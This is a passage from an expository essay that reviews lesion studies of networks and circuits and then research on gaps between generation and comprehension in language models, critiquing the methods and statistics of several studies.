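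Two such copies would show a perfect double dissociation even though they differ only in the strength of one feedback signal. So this is a trade-off of the kind described in the previous section, and adding the intact network as a third case would not rule it out.

### The tails of a bell curve

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, show how chance can produce a double dissociation in English inflection. Some psychologists think people use different mental processes for regular forms ("house", "houses") and irregular ones ("mouse", "mice"), and cite patients who are much better at one than the other.

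Juola and Plunkett trained a network to form plurals and past tenses, using the same single layer of 200 hidden units for every word. The training set had 3,226 nouns and verbs, including 26 irregular nouns and 122 irregular verbs. Before any damage, the network got 99% of regular nouns right, 97% of regular verbs, 90% of irregular verbs and 77% of irregular nouns. Juola and Plunkett then created 1,065 simulated patients, each time starting from the intact trained network and damaging a random 3% of its connections. The patients therefore differed only in which connections were damaged.

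Most of the damaged copies were moderately impaired, a few hardly at all, and a few severely. The scores for regular verbs, for example, formed a skewed bell curve. Scores for different kinds of word were positively but loosely correlated. Some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the reverse, so any pair with one copy of each kind made a double dissociation.

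As in a large clinic, extreme cases are bound to turn up by chance. If the gap between two scores follows a normal distribution, about one damaged copy in 740 will have a gap at least three standard deviations above the average, and as many will be equally far below it. A run of 1,065 lesions should produce one or two of each. A researcher who published only those cases would report two striking and opposite deficits. Retesting would confirm both, because chance affected only which words the damage hit, and a damaged copy gives the same answers every time.

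Their evidence is weaker for some comparisons than for others. The intact network knew only 20 irregular nouns, so each one was worth five percentage points of the adjusted score, and losing a few by chance could produce a dramatic dissociation. Extreme pairs were easy to find in every comparison except regular against irregular verbs, the one closest to the long dispute over the past tense. Hardly any damaged copies were far better at irregular verbs than at regular ones.

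The size of the network may matter too. Bullinaria argues that in a small network a single unit can contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module. In simulations with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total, because other contributions offset them, but with 100 hidden units very few were. As networks grow, the effects of random damage average out, and apparent double dissociations become single ones in which damage impairs irregular items more than regular ones.

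Juola and Plunkett used only one size of network, so we cannot tell from their results whether the tails would shrink in a larger one. But Bullinaria also reports that frequent irregular items and rare regular items can doubly dissociate even in a large network without modules. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, and which matters more depends on the kind of damage.

### Modules without matching dissociations

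In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) studied a flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory registers. Its input is a stream of the letters *a* and *b*. While a control signal is on, the circuit repeats each letter as it arrives. When the signal goes off, the circuit ignores new input and keeps producing the last letter, a behavior they call rehearsal.

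The circuit has seven logic gates. Chater and Ganis cut each wire in turn and broke the gates in several ways. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine only rehearsal, and 16 both. A neuropsychologist would probably conclude from these results that the circuit has a repetition module, a rehearsal module, and a switch that chooses between them.

The circuit is actually divided into input gates, which pass letters on or block them, and output gates, which form a loop that holds the current letter. Repetition and rehearsal both use both parts. In all five cases of lost repetition, the output stuck at *b* after the first *b* arrived, because the circuit could no longer change the stored letter back to *a*. This ruins repetition as soon as the input changes, but rehearsal survives because it only requires the circuit to hold a letter. Damage to parts that both tasks use therefore looks like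 the loss of a separate repetition module, though the circuit has no such module.

Chater and Ganis conclude that the inferred models bear no relation to the real circuit. That is too strong for the nine cases of lost rehearsal, because a break in the loop stops the circuit from holding a letter but still lets letters pass through. Those lesions do point to a part that matters more for rehearsal. Their explanation of the failure is more persuasive. A logic gate can fail in several ways that are equally severe by any simple count but affect the two tasks quite differently, whereas neuropsychologists often treat damage as a reduction in a module's capacity.

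In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) lesioned an exact simulation of a whole processor, the 3,510-transistor MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and other early computers. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped some games but not others, including some whose removal stopped only one. By the usual reasoning, the chip would have a few transistors specific to Donkey Kong and a few specific to Space Invaders.

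Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The processor's modules include an instruction decoder, registers that hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit. All three games need these modules, so destroying one would stop every game without revealing what that module does. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs, of the three games, belongs to some simple circuit, such as an adder, and would probably matter for other games that nobody tested. Jonas and Kording accept that a larger lesion, such as removing the entire graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, but they do not regard that as understanding the machine.

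### What averaging and prediction can fix

Juola and Plunkett suggest a remedy for the accidents in their own network, which is to damage the same network repeatedly and report the average. Stating the prediction beforehand also helps. According to Malharin and colleagues, Plaut predicted which of two pathways would matter more for abstract words and which for concrete ones. The average results matched the prediction, although individual lesions to either pathway sometimes had the opposite effect. Two lesions that produced extreme results by chance would be unlikely to pass such a test.

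The averages should cover separately trained networks as well as separate lesions. When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network still got 75% of the food words right, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. This resembled the selective deficits that some patients have for particular categories. The food advantage disappeared when they trained a second version of the network from different starting weights and damaged it in the same place, so the network's design did not require it.

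Neither averaging nor advance prediction settles what a reliable dissociation means. Plaut and Shallice's crossover holds on average, even though their network has no module for concrete words. Averaging would change nothing in the microprocessor simulation, which has no randomness, so if disabling a transistor stops Donkey Kong once, it will do so every time. Advance prediction would not help much either, because someone could correctly predict that disabling the same transistor will stop the game again and still be wrong about what the transistor does.

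The remaining problem is the choice of tasks. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, because a failure would then have been evidence about arithmetic. They add that it is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to find behaviour that needs only one kind of computation from a brain. Language models present a similar difficulty, since writing a summary and answering questions about a story, like playing a video game, each require many kinds of computation.

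## Models that fail questions about what they wrote

The simplest way to look for a dissociation in a language model is a task contrast, which compares an unaltered model's scores on two tests. The best-known study of this kind is *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). West, Lu and colleagues proposed that generative models learn to produce expert-looking work without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level.

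### The Generative AI Paradox

Let *g* be a score for generation and *u* a score for what West and colleagues call understanding, which they measure with comprehension tests. For a task *t*, their hypothesis is

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

Under the hypothesis, a person who writes as well as the model should do clearly better than the model on comprehension. The margin ε should be "reasonably large", but the paper gives no number. Because the hypothesis compares models with people, a model can fit it even if it scores higher on comprehension than on generation.

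The published formula also allows generation and understanding to be tested in different models. To cover images, West and colleagues used Midjourney to draw pictures and separate programs, such as CLIP, to match pictures with captions. A gap between two programs can't show that the two abilities are separable within one program, so only the language results could reveal a dissociation.

In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models from OpenAI, wrote answers to questions and chose answers to the same questions from a list. One item describes Austin, who has a rough day at work, goes to a bar and orders a drink. When the question was open, the model explained sensibly that Austin probably wanted to relax. When it had to choose between "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", it picked "Go to the bar". The full test used 500 items from each of 13 datasets, which covered dialogue,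 reading, summarising, common sense and simple inference. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether the written answers were acceptable.

In the interrogative test, a model wrote a text and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. For example, it expanded a short summary into a news article, then had to pick the best summary of that article. West and colleagues used only texts that workers had approved, so a bad text could not explain a wrong answer.

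Both tests need a human baseline. West and colleagues measured one for the selective test by having workers answer the multiple-choice questions and rate the reference answers that people had written for the datasets. For the interrogative test, they assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Workers answered questions about the models' texts, but nobody answered questions about a text they had written themselves.

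In 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model outscored humans at writing answers but scored below them at choosing answers. Both models did so in seven. In the interrogative test, the models often wrongly answered questions about their own texts, and workers who had not written those texts answered more accurately.

### Who the humans were

In the selective results, the human scores for writing and choosing come from different people. This complicates the apparent crossover, in which models score higher than people at writing but lower at choosing. The human writing score is for the reference answers, some of which are very short. In the item about Austin, the model's paragraph was compared with the two-word answer "Settle down".

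The human score for choosing answers comes from workers who had passed a qualifying round. Each human answer was the majority vote of three workers, according to the appendix of the preprint *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). If three people each get 85% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain from voting was probably smaller, but the models' scores had no such boost.

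The proof that a single resource can't produce a crossover doesn't help here either. It assumes that two subjects with the same amount of the resource would get the same scores, which might be roughly true of two patients but not of a person and a language model. West and colleagues report no crossover between the two language models. They suspect that the paradox is more pronounced in weaker models, because GPT-3.5 often showed it more strongly than GPT-4. Their result is therefore at best a single dissociation, and it could be a resource artefact.

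### Hard wrong answers

The study also tested GPT-4 on XSUM, a collection of news articles with short summaries. GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones belonged to other articles, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones contained subtle errors. People were accurate in both cases. Random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time with five or fewer options, so if the list was that short, something about the wrong summaries probably led GPT-4 to choose them.

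GPT-4 may have chosen wrong options partly because it had written them. To make a hard wrong option, West and colleagues replaced up to two names or similar details in the article with others from the same article, then used GPT-4's answer based on the altered version. A human had written the right option, so the two also differed in style. In a separate comparison, workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because GPT-4's were longer, more informative and more elegant. If GPT-4 also tends to select answers with these qualities, style may have influenced its choices.

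Choosing by style would still be a mistake that a careful reader would avoid, but it wouldn't show that GPT-4 was unable to catch the wrong detail. A fairer test would use two summaries that differ only in that detail. West and colleagues also made options like this, by swapping details in the human summary, and called them moderately hard. GPT-4's accuracy fell gradually as the options became harder, so style probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

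Length also seems to matter. FaithDial, a set of conversations based on documents, was the only other language dataset with hard options, and its results were quite different from XSUM's. West and colleagues found that models made the most mistakes when the answers were long and complicated. Such answers make the kind of demand that can cause a resource artefact.

The writing task was also easier. A model that summarises an article can choose which facts to include and leave out any it would get wrong. When it picks from a list of hard options, it has to check details that someone else chose.

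Some of the alleged mistakes in the interrogative test are debatable. In one of GPT-4's stories, three friends spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before one of them, an architect called Bob, sketches a country house. The researchers asked how many times Bob sketched the house, and GPT-4 answered that the story mentions one sketch. They counted this as an error, reasoning that Bob had sketched many designs over the years, but the story doesn't make clear which of the friends drew the earlier ones. They also marked GPT-4 wrong for answering that the plumbing went in after the walls, but that question is more about building houses than about reading. The researchers chose these examples in a small extra study by looking for simple questions GPT-4 got wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are.

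The preprint's appendix also describes a case in which the gap reversed. GPT-4 had to write text that followed strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with specified third, seventh and tenth words. It was often better at checking whether its text followed the rules than at writing text that did. So even within this study, the direction of the gap depended on how hard the writing was.

### Grading answers to trivia questions

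*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that answers questions well can also grade other models' answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions. Each then graded the answers of the other two, and of the weaker Vicuna-13b, without seeing an answer key. The last column of the table roughly estimates what a grader would score by approving every answer, based on how often the other models were right.

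| Model | Answering | Grading (average) | Grading Vicuna only | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 52% | 71% |

Nearly all of the gap that makes GPT-4 seem worse at grading than at answering comes from its grading of Vicuna's answers. GPT-4 graded 88% of GPT-3.5's answers and 87% of PaLM-2's correctly, about as well as it answered the questions itself. Vicuna's replies were often wrong, and many then invented new questions, which makes it harder to tell what its answer was.

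PaLM-2 graded answers no better than a grader who approved everything, although it seems to be better at grading than at answering. On questions it had answered correctly, it accepted 262 of the 313 wrong answers it graded (84%), while GPT-4 accepted about 20%.

Taken at face value, the table shows the reversed association described earlier. GPT-3.5 is better than PaLM-2 at answering but worse at grading, and GPT-4 is better than either at both tasks. A single underlying ability can't explain this pattern, but the second factor may just be how readily each model approves an answer. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 differ most when grading Vicuna's answers, where one scored below chance and the other barely above it.

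The most convincing finding, from Oh and colleagues, is that the three models graded only 80–90% of other models' answers correctly, even on questions they had already answered correctly themselves. A person who knew the answers would be expected to grade nearly all of them correctly. A model does not always apply the knowledge it used to answer a question when it grades someone else's answer.

### Potemkin understanding

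Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* with this property:

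If *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. A model might have an interpretation outside *H*, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call each of those wrongly answered questions a potemkin.

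In their main experiment, the keystone for each concept was its definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They were right 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, in three ways:

- **Classification:** deciding whether an example fits the concept.
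- **Generation:** writing an example that meets extra conditions.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it.

The reported potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. Classification is a yes-or-no question that a model can get right half the time by guessing, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks.

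Doubling the error rate corrects for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random between two answers for the rest, its error rate is (1 − *k*)/2, and doubling this gives the share it doesn't know. This assumes random guessing, but a model may instead have a consistent wrong idea or a habit of saying yes.

Critics have objected that the doubling makes failures look more common than they are. Some went too far and halved all three rates, although the generation rate was not doubled. Gemini 2.0's generation rate in game theory is 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which means the model failed every time, and doubling would have made the rate 2.

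The scaling changes how comprehension compares with generation. Classification looks harder than generation on the reported rates but easier on plain error rates. The next table gives plain error rates by subject, as simple averages across the seven models.

| Subject | Misclassified examples | Failed to generate an example |
|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% |
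| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% |

In game theory the models were much worse at generation, and with psychological biases they were worse at classification. Doubling the classification errors doesn't change the direction of either difference. The differences between the tasks are an obvious explanation. In game theory, a model might have to invent a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of optimal outcomes, and a program checked the result. For biases, it wrote a short example that showed two biases and avoided a third. The classification task on biases used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct label was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

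In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 was better than Claude 3.5 at classifying examples but worse at making edits. R1 misclassified 9% of examples and Claude 21%, while R1 failed at 50% of the edits and Claude at 31%. Both differences are slightly more than twice their standard errors. However, seven models and three subjects allow 63 such comparisons, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not predict this one. The two models also come from different companies and were trained differently, so the contrast is weak evidence about the parts of either.

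Writing a definition is itself generation, so a model that defines a concept correctly and then fails to apply it does not show a dissociation between generation and comprehension. In the paper's leading example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fails to complete a poem that follows it, and then recognises that its own line doesn't rhyme. The model fails at generating the line, while its explanation and judgement are right, which is the opposite of what critics of language models usually allege.

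### Models that reject their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models' misunderstandings were at least consistent. They asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether the text it had written was an example. The reported incoherence score was 0.22, again doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time.

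Models varied widely. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30%, though Claude's rate rose to 52% in game theory. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer, contradicted themselves in 2% of cases or fewer. This suggests that much of the problem depends on how much reasoning a model does before it answers, though these two models also differ from the others in training.

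A contradiction alone does not show whether generation or comprehension failed. If a model writes a bad haiku and then rejects it, generation has failed and comprehension has succeeded. If it rejects a good haiku that it wrote, comprehension has failed. Both cases count equally toward the incoherence score, so the score can reveal inconsistency but not a dissociation.

A second automated test started with questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model got a question right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers in separate queries. It also graded versions of those answers that it had edited to contain an error. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

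The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the corresponding score of 0.62 a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model misunderstands something and accepts its own wrong answer. But the grading instructions allowed a "correct" only if the answer and its reasoning were completely correct, so a model could lose marks for objecting to a loose explanation. Reasoning models did no better here, so more reasoning doesn't fix every failure of this kind. DeepSeek-R1's error rate was 25%, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

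### Were the uses too hard?

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too weak a keystone, since a teacher would want to see a student apply the quadratic formula as well as state it. They therefore simulated longer keystones that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions, which is a good reply to the objection as far as classification goes.

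The other objection is that people who know the definitions might fail the tasks too, and the reply to it is weaker. Mancoridis and colleagues present examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they chose the examples for that purpose and did not give people the same tasks. Students often memorise a definition that they cannot apply, and many people who can define a Nash equilibrium would struggle to construct one with specified probabilities. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the 40% failure rate in generation is peculiar to models.

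Several of the literary tasks, including haiku, Shakespearean sonnets, slant rhyme and anapests, also depend on how words sound, not just on the concept. A text-only model has to infer sound from spelling and from written descriptions of pronunciation. Someone who learned English only from books might define slant rhyme perfectly and still choose words that don't rhyme. The generation prompts also added unrelated conditions, such as avoiding pronouns or starting every sentence with a verb. These extra demands make a resource artefact hard to rule out.

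### Demands of the question itself

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model knows about language. One is to read its probabilities directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The other is to quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is likely to come next. To answer, the model has to interpret the question as well as know the grammar.

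Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement of the models' probabilities, using tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. They tested six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled ordinary prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

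This gives language models only a limited defence, because Hu and Levy measure the same probabilities that a model uses to generate text. If a model assigns good probabilities but answers questions badly, the questions may be a poor test of what it knows. But the model may also have knowledge that it can use for writing and not for judging, as the paradox predicts.

Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, because extra time and resources can't help them as they help a person who has misread a sentence. Hu and Levy point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them write out their reasoning first. This is good evidence against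 the strong form of Katzir's claim, at least for models that can reason before they answer.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow an idea from child psychology. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank predicted that unnecessary task demands would similarly hurt weak models more than strong ones.

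They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with an easier method, having it choose between given answers. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with the easier method of reading its probabilities directly. The easier method usually gave higher scores, and its advantage generally shrank as models grew. This decrease was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and one of the two kinds of reasoning. In a single model tested at ten points during training, abilities also appeared earlier with the easier method.

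If the gap between generation and comprehension is a resource artefact, it should close as the resource grows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also fit this pattern, since the weaker model often showed the larger gap. But the pattern is not decisive, because the gap would also close with size if comprehension were a separate ability that developed later than generation.

Hu and Frank treat writing an answer as harder than choosing one, while the paradox concerns models that do relatively badly at choosing. They suggest that West and colleagues' result may come from the deliberately difficult wrong options in that study. The two studies also measured choice differently. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, so the model never had to read a list and report a selection, as models did in West and colleagues' study.

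Task demands can therefore explain a gap in either direction, so they are a weak explanation unless researchers measure them independently. As Glymour warned about patients, the inference depends on knowing which tasks demand the most of which parts. With models, researchers can at least vary one demand at a time. They could write the right and wrong summaries in the same style, have the model choose between them, and then compare the probabilities it gives to each. If the gap disappeared when they used the probabilities, it would be due to the act of choosing, not a failure to tell the summaries apart. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

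### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on later models, so it is unclear whether the failures persist. West and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a related test of newer models. The models had to decide whether definitions of technical terms were correct, and researchers had falsified some of them, for example by removing an essential phrase. GPT-5.2 accepted a definition of a backup component that omitted the condition for the backup to take over, which is that the main component fails. In its reasoning, the model had paraphrased the definition with that condition restored. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake about demand paging, in which a computer loads parts of a program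 into memory only when it needs them. Its reasoning included that condition, but it still approved a definition without it.

In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. That count alone does not show that reasoning makes models worse, because it omits the cases in which reasoning helped. But the two examples are informative because the models had written down what they needed about the terms' meanings and still failed to check the wording in front of them, much as a proofreader can overlook a missing word in a familiar phrase.

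## Models that judge better than they produce

In many studies, language models show the opposite pattern and judge answers better than they produce them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Developers often rely on it, for example by having a model write several answers and keep the one it judges best.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between what a model can judge and what it can produce. A model with a factual gap might confirm that Paris is the capital of France but fail to name the capital when asked. A computational gap arises because finding a solution takes more work than checking one. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers better writing than it can produce. Davidson and colleagues found factual gaps in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also found them in smaller models, which learned to verify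 new facts before they could state them.

### Listing words and checking words

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a task that needs almost no knowledge. They gave models 240 lists of 15 English words, each with a simple rule such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In the listing task, the model had to write out every word that fitted the rule. In the judging task, it answered yes or no about one word at a time. A program worked out the right answers.

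The score for a list, called F1, penalises both missing words and wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × (words correctly listed) / (words listed + words that fit)

If five words fit and a model lists four, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues scored the "yes" answers in the judging task the same way. A model that listed exactly the words it would approve when judging them one at a time would therefore score about the same on both tasks. About a third of the words fitted, so a model that copied out the whole list, or said yes to every word, would score just under 0.5.

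The table shows the main results, with gaps calculated before rounding. Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba, and 3B means 3 billion weights.

| Model | Listing | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
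| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Even the largest Qwen2.5 model listed words no better than it would have by copying out everything. The gap between judging and producing did not close as these models grew, and the newer Qwen3 models improved on both tasks without narrowing it. The gap differed a lot between model families. It was 0.34 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.04 in Mistral-7B.

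Which model has the larger gap also depends on the material. When Chen and colleagues replaced the words with whole numbers and used rules such as "is prime", GPT-5.1's gap fell to 0.04 and Claude Opus's rose to 0.14.

### One store of knowledge, two levels of difficulty

The models in the table had to answer without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on for 120 of the lists, GPT-5.1 scored 0.98 on both tasks, and Claude Opus scored 0.96 for listing and nearly 1.00 for judging. The models could apply the rules, then, but had trouble producing the whole list in one pass.

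To answer a yes-or-no question, the model makes one decision about one given word. To write a list, it has to find the next word that fits, testing and skipping others on the way, and notice when no more words fit. Without written reasoning, it has nowhere to record those intermediate decisions.

Another version of the task, in which the models wrote yes or no for each of the 15 words in a single answer, supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.71 this way, about the same as when it judged the words in separate queries (0.72) and far better than when it listed them (0.48). Writing 15 labels is also generation, so this model's problem was specific to lists. The 7B model did worse with labels (0.47) than with separate queries (0.65), so smaller models have other difficulties too.

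Chen and colleagues also asked three Qwen2.5 models to write each rule as a short program, then ran the programs on the words. The 3B model's programs scored 0.999, although the model scored only 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing. The prompt had already stated the rule in English, so the model only had to translate it into code. Even so, the same model can be better or worse at generating than at judging with the same words, depending on what it has to generate.

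Facts produce a gap for a different reason. Suppose a model's probabilities for the capital of Australia are 0.5 for Sydney, 0.4 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne (these numbers are invented). Asked to name the capital, it will probably say Sydney. If it only has to choose between Canberra and Melbourne, the same probabilities will lead it to choose correctly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) points out that if the right word is more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, it must also be more probable than any single alternative. Therefore, if a model that always produces its most probable word passes the production test, it can't fail a comprehension test scored in this way.

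*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that to generate a solution to a reasoning problem, a model has to find a chain of valid steps from the question to the answer. Checking a solution only requires examining the steps already written.

Generation is not always harder. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) considers formal grammars, sets of rules that a program can use to generate or recognise sentences. Generation is trivial if any grammatical sentence will do, but it can be very hard if the sentence must meet further conditions. A recogniser must always handle the sentence it is given. This difference in constraints may explain much of the disagreement between studies of language models. West and colleagues' models had more freedom when writing than when choosing, while Chen and colleagues' listing task had only one correct list.

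### Listeners and speakers

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on pragmatics, the study of what is appropriate to say in a given context. The models had to produce appropriate answers as "speakers" and judge answers as "listeners". Many did better as listeners, and Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that the two roles draw on partly distinct capabilities, but two of their three tasks are weak evidence for this.

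One task used questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?". As a speaker, the model had to reject the assumption. As a listener, it had to label another answer as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. In one dataset, Mistral-7B rejected only 2% of the false assumptions but labelled 33% of the answers correctly, which is no better than random labelling. The listener's prompt also stated the false assumption, whereas the speaker had to notice it.

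In a reasoning task, a speaker supplied a missing colour to make a conclusion follow from a set of statements, and a listener judged whether a finished conclusion followed. Llama-8B scored 3% as a speaker and 51% as a listener, but random guessing would score about 50% as a listener. Several models also failed to answer in the required format.

The speaker and listener roles are better matched in the third task. The task used short German stories in which the context favours one of two words, such as "the" over "a" when there is only one of something. The speaker chose between the two words, and the listener judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate, so guessing gives about 50% in both roles. The models discussed below almost always followed the required format.

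| Model | Listening | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

Sieker and Zarrieß also compared the roles item by item. GPT-4o chose the right word for only 64% of the items it had judged correctly, but for all the items it had judged wrongly. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a mistake may even interfere with choosing the right word.

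Their own breakdown of the results suggests a simpler explanation. Many models tend to choose "a" whatever the context. When "a" is right, they nearly always choose it but sometimes misjudge sentences with "the". When "the" is right, they often choose wrongly but judge almost perfectly. Pooling the two kinds of item makes success at choosing correlate with failure at judging, even if neither task interferes with the other.

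### Who "he" refers to

People show a well-known asymmetry between production and interpretation. After "John infuriated Bill", they might continue the story with a sentence about either man. If the next sentence starts with "He", they are more likely to make it about John, the subject of the first sentence.

They don't need separate knowledge for this. By Bayes' theorem,

P(John | "he") ∝ P("he" | John) × P(John)

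Suppose the next sentence is equally likely to be about John or Bill, and writers use "he" for 80% of mentions of John but only 40% of mentions of Bill (the figures are invented). Once the reader sees "he", the probability that the sentence is about John rises from 50% to 67%. Both estimates rely on the same knowledge, but the second also takes the pronoun into account.

In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for this asymmetry in two Llama models, a Qwen model and GPT-4o. They used 541 sentences for each task and four kinds of prompt, including yes-or-no questions and requests to continue the story. In earlier research, people chose the subject more often in interpretation than in production, by 16.8 percentage points after verbs like "infuriate" and 35.2 after verbs like "praise". With yes-or-no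 questions, the 70B Llama model's differences were 20.8 and 31.0 points.

That match came from one of 16 combinations of model and prompt. Six showed a tendency in the same direction as people's, and only this one came close to it in size. The "production" task in this combination asked only whether the next sentence's pronoun would refer to a particular person, so the model didn't produce a sentence. Models generally resembled people least when they continued the story, as people had.

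In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) compared the roles without asking the model any questions about language. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics, then recalculated the probability of each word in the same poem after different prompts. Across several wordings, a prompt to rate the poem changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as another prompt to write it. Four other models showed the same tendency. Asking the model to rate rather than write therefore affects its calculation, but neither this experiment nor Lam and colleagues' has right answers, so neither can show a dissociation.

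### Opposite gaps in different studies

West and colleagues' result and Chen and colleagues' do not together establish a double dissociation, because the tests changed along with the models, from writing and choosing summaries to listing and judging words. Even one model, Qwen2.5-3B, shows gaps in both directions. It is better at judging words than listing them, and better still at writing the rule as a program. Opposite gaps in two models therefore need not reflect any difference between the models.

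Chen and colleagues face the same problem in research on software tests. They cite Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, who found that models are better at writing a test's expected result than at judging whether such a result is correct. Chen and colleagues reply that this study had models judge test code, whereas their own had models judge candidate programs. The reply is reasonable, and it is also a good reason not to treat judging as a single task.

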